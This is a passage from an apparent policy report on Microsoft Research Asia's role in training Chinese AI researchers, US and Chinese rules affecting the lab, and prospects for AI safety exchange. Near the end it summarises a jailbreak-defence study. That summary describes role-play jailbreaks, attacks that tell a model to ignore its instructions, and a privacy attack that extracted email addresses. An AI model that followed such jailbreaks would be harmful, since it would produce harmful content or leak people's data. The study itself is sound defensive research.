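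The same problem affects the partner limits. If papers with NUDT stopped appearing, that would be good evidence that formal collaboration had stopped, since academics on both sides want credit for their work, but weaker evidence that informal contact had. Two researchers can discuss an unpublished result at a conference, or a former intern can ask an old supervisor for advice, without co-authoring a paper.

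## What career records show about training China's AI researchers

Microsoft's Beijing lab has trained thousands of students, far more than it ever employed as researchers, and some of them went on to senior jobs at Chinese AI companies. Career records show fairly well where these students went, but much less about what the lab did for them, because it picked students who would probably have done well anywhere.

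### How the lab trained people

Some people learned to do research by taking a job at the lab straight after university. Many more came as students, through internships, fellowships or joint doctorates with Chinese universities.

The joint doctorate kept students at the lab longest. Southeast University (2022), in Nanjing, described it in a brochure for applicants. Supervisors from the university and Microsoft jointly chose students in their third undergraduate year. The students spent their fourth year at the lab, where they began research and wrote their undergraduate thesis. They then returned to the university for a year of doctoral courses, and from the second year did research under both supervisors. They spent three or four years of the doctorate at the lab.

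Xi'an Jiaotong University (2016) offered two to four students a trial year at the lab and expected to admit no more than two of them to the joint doctorate. Their classmates would come from universities including USTC, Sun Yat-sen University, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Beihang and Harbin belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, the group of universities from which the lab reportedly later stopped recruiting interns.

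The fellowship funded doctoral students across the Asia-Pacific region who were just starting their research, and offered them an internship at the lab. Microsoft's *A story that has lasted twenty years* describes its effect on Zhi-Hua Zhou, one of the first winners and now a well-known computer science professor at Nanjing University. In 1999 Zhou spent two months at the lab, where he first saw a digital library of engineering papers. He took papers back to Nanjing on disks and says they were his most important source for years, because the university probably did not get the library until 2004. The fellowship also paid for him to attend conferences abroad. After he gave a talk in Nanjing about one of them, Kai Yu, who later founded the chip company Horizon Robotics, came to his dormitory to discuss it and went on to take up AI research.

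A student today can find most AI papers free online, so the lab probably made more difference to someone like Zhou than to an equally able student 20 years later.

The lab also influenced people who never worked there. In 2002 Microsoft and China's Ministry of Education agreed on the Great Wall Plan, a programme to improve computer science research and teaching at Chinese universities. They renewed it four times, most recently in 2015. According to Microsoft's *微软连续10年荣获教育部最佳合作伙伴奖* (2016), the lab carried out the plan through joint research, new courses and academic exchanges. An online lecture series the lab made with Tsinghua University had over 40,000 registrations by January 2016.

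Some of this training continues. In September 2024 Microsoft advertised for two to four interns in Beijing or Shanghai to join one of the lab's research groups. The lab also runs three-month visits for young academics, and Microsoft owns any intellectual property they develop there (Asia Education Review's *Microsoft Research Asia Launches 2026 StarTrack Program*). The lab has taken the joint doctorate abroad under a five-year agreement with the National University of Singapore (FutureCIO's *NUS and Microsoft Research Asia partner to advance AI research*).

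### How many people it trained

Most of the published counts come from Microsoft. Its internship figures are from *Stars of Tomorrow*, an undated company page about the internship programme. *My Year at MSRA* (2014), a former student's memoir, gives a rare figure from outside the company.

| People counted | Number | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "alumni" | About 7,000 | 1998 to 2018 | Microsoft |
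| Internships offered | More than 400 a year | Since the programme began | Microsoft |
| Fellows | 429, from more than 50 universities | The first two decades from 1999 | Microsoft |
| Joint doctoral students | More than 200, from 14 Chinese universities | 1998 to 2022 | Southeast University |
| USTC students spending their final undergraduate year at the lab | About 18 a year | Around 2013 | *My Year at MSRA* |

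These groups overlap. Yingce Xia, for example, was a USTC joint doctoral student, an intern and a 2016 fellow, and then joined the lab's staff.

Microsoft did not define "alumni", but most of the 7,000 must have been interns, since the lab has only ever had a few hundred staff. However, more than 400 internships a year would come to over 8,000 in two decades, which is more than the alumni total. The internship figure may describe only recent years, or some students may have interned more than once. It is safe to say the total is in the thousands, but it includes both people who spent a summer at the lab and people who spent a decade there.

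### The four authors of ResNet

Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun published the lab's most famous paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, in 2015, and all four left within four years. Until the paper, usually called ResNet, adding more layers to a neural network eventually made it harder to train and less accurate. ResNet added shortcuts that carried information around each group of layers, so the layers only had to learn a correction. This made much deeper and more accurate networks practical.

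Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, traced the four careers in MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019). (MacroPolo was the Paulson Institute's research group on China.) All four authors had studied at Chinese universities up to doctoral level, He in Hong Kong. None of them appeared to have lived or worked outside China before the paper came out. By October 2019 they had moved as follows:

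- Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI research lab in California in 2016.
- Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, the facial recognition company that the US had just put on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang.
- Jian Sun also joined Megvii and became its chief scientist.
- Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing, with two other people from the lab.

Microsoft had little time to exploit the discovery before its competitors did. The researchers put the ResNet paper online right after winning the 2015 ImageNet contest, a leading image recognition competition, and other companies quickly adopted the method. DeepMind used it in AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go better than any earlier system. Sheehan thought Microsoft probably gained most in recruitment, because ResNet made the lab more attractive to the next generation of graduates.

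Megvii could have used ResNet without hiring anyone, but hiring Zhang and Sun gave it two people with the skills to produce further advances. Sheehan concluded that Megvii and the Chinese surveillance agencies that buy its products "gained big" from the hires, although he thought Facebook had gained the most by hiring He.

Sheehan chose ResNet because it was the most-cited paper in any academic field, with 25,256 citations from 2014 to July 2019. That makes it a good test of who benefits from the lab's greatest successes, but a poor guide to what happened to a typical intern.

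### Alumni at other Chinese companies

Many claims about famous alumni are hard to check. Reuters reported that people from the lab became senior leaders at SenseTime, another facial recognition company, and DeepSeek, but did not name them. In 2019, MacroPolo listed Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and ByteDance's head of technology strategy as alumni, giving only their job titles.

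In a commentary, the Foundation for American Innovation names several people, including Tang Xiao'ou of SenseTime and Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance. Tang's inclusion fits the Reuters report. But the foundation says only that they passed through "Microsoft's labs", which could mean another part of the company. From ByteDance, MacroPolo mentions only the head of technology strategy, and it would probably have mentioned Zhang too if he had also worked at MSRA.

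The link to DeepSeek is clearer for Daya Guo, who did a joint doctorate with Sun Yat-sen University and MSRA, according to *Where did the DeepSeek team study*. Guo was one of 18 "core contributors" among the 194 people credited on DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, and also worked on all four of DeepSeek's earlier papers.

One person in such a senior position is reasonable evidence that the lab's training reached DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek depended on that training.

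### What larger studies found

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a research catalogue that records where authors worked. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent only a year in the United States.

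In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers, which added two newer papers and brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded career at Chinese institutions, slightly below the 55.2% of the year before. The share was lower among the company's core researchers, with only 10 of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers having a purely Chinese record.

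These results are harder to interpret because MSRA is an American lab in Beijing. A count based on location would classify a student who spent four years there and never left China as domestic, so some of DeepSeek's "domestic" researchers may have trained with Microsoft.

Few of DeepSeek's researchers are likely to have passed through Microsoft Research Asia. In the 2025 study, which covered the records of 211 DeepSeek authors, Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities tied for fourth among the institutions where those authors had worked or studied, with ten people each. Microsoft was not in the top three, so it can't have had more than ten. Students at the lab who listed only their university on their papers would be missing from that count. But even a few more would be a small part of DeepSeek's staff, and their importance would depend on how senior they were.

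OpenAlex also seems to confuse people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston report that some of DeepSeek's authors currently work at Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and similar places, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. They also describe Guo's career as passing through several countries, although according to the other account, Guo took both degrees at Sun Yat-sen. Such mistakes mostly add foreign jobs to Chinese careers, so the share of researchers who never left China is probably higher than the studies found.

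Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. This seems at first to contradict the DeepSeek results, in which most authors with American experience had gone back to China.

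Both results can be right because they come from different groups of people. A sample of DeepSeek's authors will consist mainly of people who chose to work in China. The other sample, drawn from people who were in the United States in 2019, leaves out anyone who had already gone home or had never come. Neither study can show what share of the Beijing lab's trainees ended up in each country.

MacroPolo's *The Talent* comes closest to an answer. It followed the lab's fellows from 2009 and 2010, and nearly half of those who did their doctorates at Chinese universities later worked overseas. This method is fairer than starting with a successful company and tracing its staff's careers backward, because Microsoft chose the fellows before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. But the group was small, since the lab averaged only about 21 fellows a year across the whole region. "Worked overseas"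 could also mean anything from a year in Singapore to a career in California.

### Who benefited

The Foundation for American Innovation accuses Microsoft of training "a generation of Chinese AI experts" and of passing on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance state. Microsoft's own researchers have supported the first claim. Baining Guo, one of the lab's leaders, told Microsoft in 2018 that he was most proud of having trained people "not just for Microsoft", but for China's whole internet industry. He added that some people say more than half of the country's technology leaders came from the lab.

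That last claim can't be used as a statistic because nobody has defined "technology leader" or counted how many there are. It does show that the lab's managers saw losing staff to Chinese companies as an achievement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, called the lab the "seed capital" for much of China's AI industry in a 2022 article by the news site Protocol. A blog excerpted the article as *Microsoft helped build AI in China. Chinese AI helped build Microsoft* (2023).

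The accusation about surveillance is well founded in one case, because two researchers who co-wrote the ResNet paper went to work for Megvii, but it is harder to apply to the thousands of other people who trained at the lab. The same article describes a former MSRA researcher who helped an energy company run coal-fired power stations more efficiently, after one of the company's leaders asked the lab for help. This also used the lab's expertise to help a Chinese company, but few people would call it a security threat.

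Defenders of the lab say its results were public, as Microsoft told the Senate. Welch and Schneider (2023) made a similar argument when introducing an interview in *AI's Regulatory Future*. This argument works better against complaints about papers such as ResNet than against complaints about training, because joint doctoral students also spent years learning how to choose a problem and rescue a failing experiment.

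Microsoft also benefited greatly. It credits the lab with work behind many products, including face login in Windows and the voice of Cortana, its former digital assistant. Microsoft kept some of the people it trained. Tao Qin, for example, won the fellowship in 2006, became a senior researcher at the lab and later interviewed applicants for the same award.

Microsoft and its Chinese competitors could both gain from the same training, so none of this contradicts the critics. The disagreement is over how much of China's AI talent would have developed without the lab.

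In 2019, Sheehan thought China's AI industry would have grown significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the lab in 1998, but he was much less sure what would have happened if Washington had forced Microsoft to close it in 2012. Kaiming He and Sun had worked together for three years by then. If the lab had closed, they might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, to Baidu, which opened its own deep learning institute in 2013, or to a military laboratory that did not publish its work.

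The claim that China's AI researchers would have developed without Microsoft Research Asia is weak for the lab's first decade, when a Nanjing student had to carry papers home on disks. It is much more convincing for the 2020s, when Chinese universities and companies can train most of DeepSeek's researchers themselves.

### How to measure the lab's own effect

A list of famous alumni can't show how much the lab did to train China's AI researchers. Fifty names would be less than 1% of the 7,000 people Microsoft counted. The lab also chose its students from among the best in China, so their success may show only that its interviewers were good at spotting talent.

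A better test would compare people the lab accepted with similar people it narrowly turned down. Microsoft already has the records to do this for its fellowship, which had a separate award for nominees who did not win. A researcher could compare their careers with those of the winners from the same year. If the two groups published equally good work and took similar jobs, the fellowship probably made little difference. If the winners did much better, it probably helped, though the judges may also have seen strengths in them that aren't in the records.

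The rejected candidates were often very good. Seunghoon Hong, a South Korean student, failed to win the fellowship in 2013, won it the next year and became a professor at one of South Korea's leading technical universities. He counts as a success for the lab on a list of alumni, but he might well have become a professor even if Microsoft had rejected him again.

Microsoft started the joint doctorate with some universities before others, so a researcher could also check whether students began to do better after their university joined. The lab reportedly decided to stop taking interns from the Seven Sons, which would make it possible to check whether their students' research suffered as a result. If it did not, critics would have less reason to think the lab was still giving China something it could not get elsewhere.

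### Lasting ties between the two countries

Shared training could help American and Chinese developers exchange safety knowledge if it left them with colleagues they trusted on the other side. In 2018 Eric Chang, a senior director at the lab, told Microsoft that the lab's "close-knit ecosystem" of alumni was one of its greatest contributions to Chinese research. The company said that people who left often kept close relationships with it and built partnerships.

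Microsoft was describing its own network and gave no numbers. Most of the known ties are also within one country or with Microsoft itself. Ren founded Momenta with other people from the lab, but all of them were in China. Seven of Zhou's students won the fellowship, which shows a lasting link between the lab and a Chinese university, not between competing companies.

People still move between China and the United States. Jing Liu earned her first degree at Nanjing University and her doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison before joining MSRA in October 2024. She is due to start as an assistant professor at the University of Utah in January 2027 (Zhang (2026), in *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA*). Her recent work includes a system that makes it harder for AI agents to delete or leak a user's files by mistake.

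Sheehan and Zhuang call the Chinese and American research communities "deeply intertwined". Their main example is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI. Many American start-ups now use Moonshot's open models. Yang's career shows that people and models move between the two countries, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot's engineers discuss unpublished problems with former classmates at American companies.

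Co-authored papers would be better evidence. If people who had overlapped at the lab kept writing together after one joined an American company and the other a Chinese one, that would show their working relationship had lasted. But papers would not record the private conversations that matter most for an urgent warning about a flaw.

Former colleagues may know whom to call, but an engineer at OpenAI or DeepSeek would still need the company's permission to share anything confidential. More of China's best researchers now stay in the country for their whole training, so fewer of them may have former colleagues at American developers.

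## How Washington, Beijing and other US companies have treated such labs

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly ordered Microsoft to close the Beijing lab. US officials have asked about the lab privately, one senator has tried to outlaw its AI research, and Congress has banned anyone in China from the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Chinese government has steered its own offices away from foreign software and, in 2026, began controlling when leading AI researchers may travel. IBM and Amazon closed research operations in China during these years, although no law required them to.

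### The outbound investment rule

The Biden administration privately asked Microsoft about the lab while drafting limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according to two people quoted in tech4sn's copy of the New York Times article. The article doesn't report what officials asked or whether they wanted the lab closed.

The Treasury Department issued its final rule on outbound investment on 28 October 2024. The rule bans some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and requires investors to tell the Treasury about others (Cleary Gottlieb, *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025*, 2024). The law firm Robinson Cole notes that the rule covers building new facilities, and that an American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a banned investment. But an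 exception for transfers within a company broadly allows a parent to keep funding work that its subsidiary was already doing (Thompson Hine, 2024).

The rule is therefore a bigger obstacle to a company that wants to open an AI lab in China than to Microsoft, which opened one in 1998. This difference may not have influenced Microsoft's answers, since many American companies own Chinese subsidiaries and would have wanted the same exception.

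### Senator Hawley's bill

Members of Congress have been much more openly hostile. In December 2023 Brad Smith met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and said Microsoft was willing to take part in the digital transformation of China's economy. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on China, told the company that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI for "evil techno-totalitarian purposes", according to IBTimes UK. Josh Hawley urged Congress to block such partnerships, and a month later he called on Microsoft to shut the lab.

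Hawley turned that demand into a bill on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's new model had alarmed the American industry. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would forbid American people and companies to:

- do AI research or development in China, including Hong Kong and Macau;
- do it anywhere else for, or together with, a Chinese company, university or laboratory;
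- transfer information about AI research directly to or from China, or to or from any of those organisations;
- import AI technology from China or export it there.

The bill would end the Beijing lab's AI research because it treats any company controlled by an American company as American. Even if everyone moved to Vancouver, researchers there could no longer work with professors at Chinese universities. The bill's definition of research includes some training in research methods, so the ban would probably cover the lab's interns too. Its definition of AI includes any automated process that uses computation to help someone make a decision, which could include a spreadsheet.

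The bill would also ban nearly all company-level AI safety exchange. It has no exception for safety work or for research that is already public. If an engineer at an American developer emailed DeepSeek about a way to bypass the safeguards on DeepSeek's model, the email would count as a transfer of information about AI research. Posting the same information on an open website might still be legal, because the bill mainly targets direct transfers.

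A company that broke the research rules would face a fine of up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts, licences and grants. The government could also sue it for a further $100 million and three times any damages. For Microsoft, losing the contracts would be much worse than the fines. An individual could be fined up to $1 million, and anyone convicted who was not a US citizen could be deported.

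The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. That was still the latest action in June 2026, according to the page *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, Hawley will have to reintroduce it.

*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill could stifle innovation and weaken America's technical lead. Its argument about imports is good, because many American start-ups now build on Chinese open models and would have to stop. But the bill's failure to advance is weak evidence that other senators agree, because most bills never get past committee, including many that nobody has opposed.

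### The Pentagon cloud affair

Congress acted much faster on a narrower problem, Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had done this for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, and Microsoft got round this by having "digital escorts" in the United States supervise the foreign engineers.

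The escorts had security clearances but often lacked the technical skill to judge whether an engineer's work was dangerous, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). Microsoft said it had told the Pentagon about the arrangement and trained the escorts to protect sensitive data. Senior Pentagon officials said they hadn't known about it. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025. The plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, which makes the officials' account easier to believe.

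Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud contracts. He later announced an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. In September the Pentagon banned its technology suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers (Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025)).

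In December 2025 President Trump signed a defence law that put the ban into statute. It bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. It also requires Hegseth to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and then once a year for three years.

These engineers maintained products, and ProPublica's account does not suggest that any of them worked for MSRA. The law would also bar the lab's researchers from Pentagon systems, but they had little reason to access them. Critics of Microsoft's wider business in China have nevertheless made the affair central to their case. The consultancy Horizon Advisory listed it first among the "emergent risks" in a report that also criticises the lab. The report mistakenly calls the engineers in China the digital escorts. It also cites later ProPublica reports that Microsoft used the same arrangement for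 the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

The affair is a warning for anyone designing a safety exchange. Microsoft had a control, but it failed because the escorts doing the checking could not follow the work. The customer also says it did not know about the arrangement. If an American developer wanted to send test results to a Chinese one, a lawyer who knew export law but not machine learning would have much the same problem as the escorts. The developer would need a reviewer who could tell whether the results also revealed how to build a better model, and would be wise to tell the government about the arrangement before the press reported it.

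### The ByteDance talks

On 18 November 2026 the House Select Committee on China asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing on reported talks with ByteDance. The news site The Information had reported that Microsoft was close to a $500 million deal that would let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through Azure, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*. It also said Microsoft was pursuing similar deals with other Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

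John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026) that it was unacceptable for a company with "crucial contracts with the Pentagon" to arm ByteDance with advanced technology. He accused leading American companies of "playing both sides" of the AI race. Microsoft replied that it was committed to complying with the law and enforcing its terms of service, and would not discuss confidential negotiations.

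Moolenaar did not say the deal would be illegal. His committee can't block a sale by itself, but it can call executives to explain one in public. A company that plans to share safety knowledge with a Chinese developer should therefore expect questions even if its lawyers have approved the plan.

A warning about a flaw would be easier to defend than a $500 million sale, because the sender makes no money and gives away much less. But Moolenaar's objection to helping China "catch up" would apply to some safety work. For example, a method that stops a model from making things up makes it both safer and a better product. Advice on recognising attempts to extract bioweapons instructions would do little for sales, so it would be a better subject for a first exchange.

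Two days later Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, published a joint report with another House committee, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Its title suggests that the committees are as worried about American companies using Chinese AI as about Chinese companies using American AI.

### China's push for domestic software

Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust Microsoft. By the mid-2010s, leaks had shown that American technology companies helped Washington spy on foreign governments. Microsoft responded with a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Satya Nadella personally negotiated its release with finance ministry officials.

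The product did not sell as well as Microsoft hoped. Around its launch in 2017, China introduced guidelines for buying "safe and reliable" technology, and Microsoft says the government has never accepted a foreign operating system as meeting them. Officials can still buy Windows, but they face more security checks and need extra approval. Reuters reviewed six government purchasing guides from December 2023 to May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth allowed the special edition of Windows with additional conditions.

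These guidelines cover what the state buys, so they don't restrict research at a foreign-owned lab. But they weaken one of Microsoft's reasons for having a lab in Beijing, since goodwill from training Chinese students is worth less if officials won't buy the company's software. Microsoft has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China in five years, according to corporate filings that Reuters reviewed.

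Microsoft's security work has also caused friction with Chinese officials. Smith told a House committee in June 2024 that he "got pushed" on a visit to Beijing in December 2023 because people there were unhappy about Microsoft's published reports on Chinese cyberattacks (The Washington Times). An American AI developer could meet the same reaction if it published an incident report that embarrassed a Chinese company or agency.

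### Chinese rules on technology, data and travel

China also restricts exports of technology and data. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export or may not export at all, and in 2020 it added some kinds of AI, including personalised recommendation. Separate rules require a government security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" abroad. Both sets of rules apply to foreign-owned companies in China. A researcher at the Beijing lab could therefore need Chinese permission to send a program to colleagues in Redmond, even if US law would let those colleagues send the same program to Beijing.

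Since 15 September 2026, State Council Order No. 841 has allowed the authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which called the regulation another sign of how serious China is about preventing the transfer of important technology. China's internet regulator said the order was not aimed at ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel.

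A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *China Links Export Controls To Exit Bans*, warns that Chinese employees of multinational companies could fall under the order and might get no notice before reaching the airport. The order limits exit bans to three years for people who harmed national security while abroad, but sets no limit for breaches of the technology rules. The government had not published guidance on how it would decide who was a danger.

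The order applies to Chinese citizens regardless of employer, so it covers most of the Beijing lab's staff. It is also blunter than its American equivalent. US law restricts what a company may tell a Chinese researcher in Redmond, but China can stop the researcher from going there.

The Chinese government has separately restricted travel by leading AI researchers who have broken no rule. In March 2025 it advised AI executives against visiting the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some senior people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children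 of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

These reports rest on unnamed sources and do not mention Microsoft. China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. But Bloomberg's sources said officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer, so working for an American company would not necessarily keep a researcher off the list.

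The greater risk for Microsoft may be that it has already moved AI researchers out of China once. Manus, an AI start-up, began in China and relocated to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026, China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The authorities also barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. Microsoft's transfers to Vancouver differed because the researchers already worked for an American company, but Chinese officials might still see the same loss of talent. A plan to move 40 leading researchers to Canada would be much riskier now than it was in 2023.

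The travel limits also make safety exchange harder in practice. A DeepSeek researcher who wants to discuss a dangerous flaw with American counterparts may need official approval to attend the meeting. A video call would avoid the travel limits, but the technology and data rules would still apply to what the researcher said. If an incident report included users' conversations, for example, the company would have to check whether it could legally send them abroad.

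### Why IBM and Amazon left and Microsoft stayed

IBM announced in August 2024 that it would close its research and development operations in China, which affected more than 1,000 employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that an IBM executive had told staff the company's infrastructure business there was declining. IBM's revenue in China had fallen by about a fifth in 2023. Most of those who lost their jobs developed and tested products, so the closure resembles cuts to Microsoft's engineering workforce more than the end of a research lab.

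Amazon is a closer comparison. In July 2025 it shut the AI lab that its cloud business had opened in Shanghai in 2018. Wang Minjie, a scientist at the lab, wrote on WeChat that the company was dissolving the team because of strategic adjustments amid US-China tension. Amazon described the closure as part of wider job cuts in its cloud business and did not blame politics. Both explanations could be true, since a company looking for savings might well start with a lab that political tension has made hard to defend.

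Google announced an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who returned to Stanford University the following year. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US military officer, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Google said it was not working with the Chinese military. The New York Times later named Google among the American companies that had "whittled down" their presence in China. Unlike Microsoft, Google had already given up its main business there after it stopped censoring search results in 2010.

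Microsoft took the opposite approach in 2010. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then its chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting, and Microsoft went on censoring Bing in China. It also invested in start-up incubators with the government. Alain Crozier, its former head in the country, told Reuters that the relationship it built was among the deepest of any technology company. President Jiang Zemin received Gates on his first visit in 1994, and in 2023 Xi Jinping called him the first American friend he had met that year. These ties may have protected the lab from Chinese pressure, but they wouldn't have helped it in Washington.

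Microsoft still makes money in China. Three people told Reuters that by the mid-2020s, its largest China-linked business was helping companies such as ByteDance and the clothing retailer Shein operate abroad. This business could explain why Microsoft stayed in China when IBM cut back, but it doesn't depend on the lab.

Support from the company's leaders is a better explanation. Gates, Smith, Peter Lee and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, all backed the lab, according to the New York Times, and Microsoft could point to products that used the lab's research. A young lab in Shanghai had a much shorter record and probably fewer senior supporters at headquarters. The Vancouver site may also have made it easier to keep the Beijing lab open, since two people described it as a backup in case more researchers had to leave.

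This comparison covers only four companies, whose labs differed in age, size and purpose. But it shows that the US government did not force American companies to close AI labs in China, because Microsoft kept one under the same laws. Amazon and IBM decided that theirs were no longer worth having. A safety exchange would be even easier to give up than a lab, since it produces neither revenue nor products. It would need a senior executive willing to defend it.

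### Official talks on AI

The two governments have kept talking about AI while restricting each other's access to it. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, where the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to US restrictions. The talks did not obviously make companies feel safer about working in China. Within days, news broke that Microsoft was offering to move hundreds of its engineers out of the country, which GZERO Media read as a sign that the company doubted it could keep working on AI there much longer.

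After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a news item linked in Hindustan Times' story on the new travel limits, *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission*. Axios reported that they had also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They planned the next exchange for November at the latest.

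Trump's own administration agreed to the channel, which makes it harder to argue that any contact with China about AI safety is disloyal. A company could cite the channel if a congressional committee asked why it had warned a Chinese rival about a flaw. But the agreement is between governments and does not exempt companies from American export law or Chinese technology rules. Moolenaar's committee challenged Microsoft over ByteDance less than two months after the summit, so the channel hasn't made commercial AI deals with China acceptable in Congress.

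A company with an urgent warning could instead ask the US government to pass it on through the channel. This would protect the company from the charge of dealing secretly with a competitor. But it would be slower, and officials would first have to understand the flaw and agree that China should know about it. Some might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness that American intelligence agencies could exploit in a Chinese model.

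## What the safety record shows about exchange between companies

The Beijing lab has published AI safety research with several Chinese universities, but there is no public sign that it has worked on safety with a Chinese AI developer. Microsoft's closest experience of sharing confidential safety knowledge with Chinese companies is with ordinary software, where it used to give Chinese security firms early warning of flaws in its products. It cut back what it told them in 2025, after hackers exploited some of those flaws.

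### A reminder for ChatGPT

A jailbreak is a message that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training, for example by telling it to play a character who has no rules. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested a simple defence. They put each user's message between two short instructions telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. A company can add these instructions without retraining the model or having access to its internals.

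The eight authors came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Tsinghua University, Sony AI and MSRA. They took 58 jailbreaks from a public website and combined each with 10 harmful requests, such as one for a blackmail letter. They ran the 580 attacks five times on each of four models, with and without the reminder.

| Model | Successful attacks without the reminder | Successful attacks with it |
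|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder was least effective on Vicuna, an open model whose developers had not focused on teaching it human values. Xie and colleagues thought a reminder could work only if the model had already learned some values. A Chinese developer could therefore copy the method for free, but would gain little from it unless its model had already had safety training.

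The 67% figure overstates how vulnerable ChatGPT was, because the researchers had first excluded jailbreaks that worked 20% of the time or less. The improvement is still real, since they used the same attacks for both measurements. The defence also mostly worked against two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding instructions, but this was a weak test because there were only two attacks and the defence's inventors ran them.

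The reminder had little effect on most ordinary tasks. The largest loss was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. The reminder offered only weak protection against some privacy attacks. One attack used a staged conversation to get ChatGPT to reveal email addresses from a company's leaked or published messages. For the more common kind of address, the reminder reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 80%.

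Xie and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 through commercial services and ChatGPT's website, and the other two models were open. Two of the university authors ran the experiments. OpenAI did not serve China, so Microsoft may have made it easier for them to use the models, but this would still have been ordinary customer access. The team published its code and data, and used only jailbreaks that were already public to avoid giving attackers new ones.

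The same team would be harder to assemble now, because USTC is on the Entity List and Microsoft mentioned no exception for safety research when it described the lab's limits on academic partners to the Senate.

Other researchers still compare newer defences with the self-reminder, as in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). These papers show that a safety method can spread widely without a private agreement between developers, though neither is evidence that any AI company has adopted the self-reminder.

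### Testing the values of American and Chinese models

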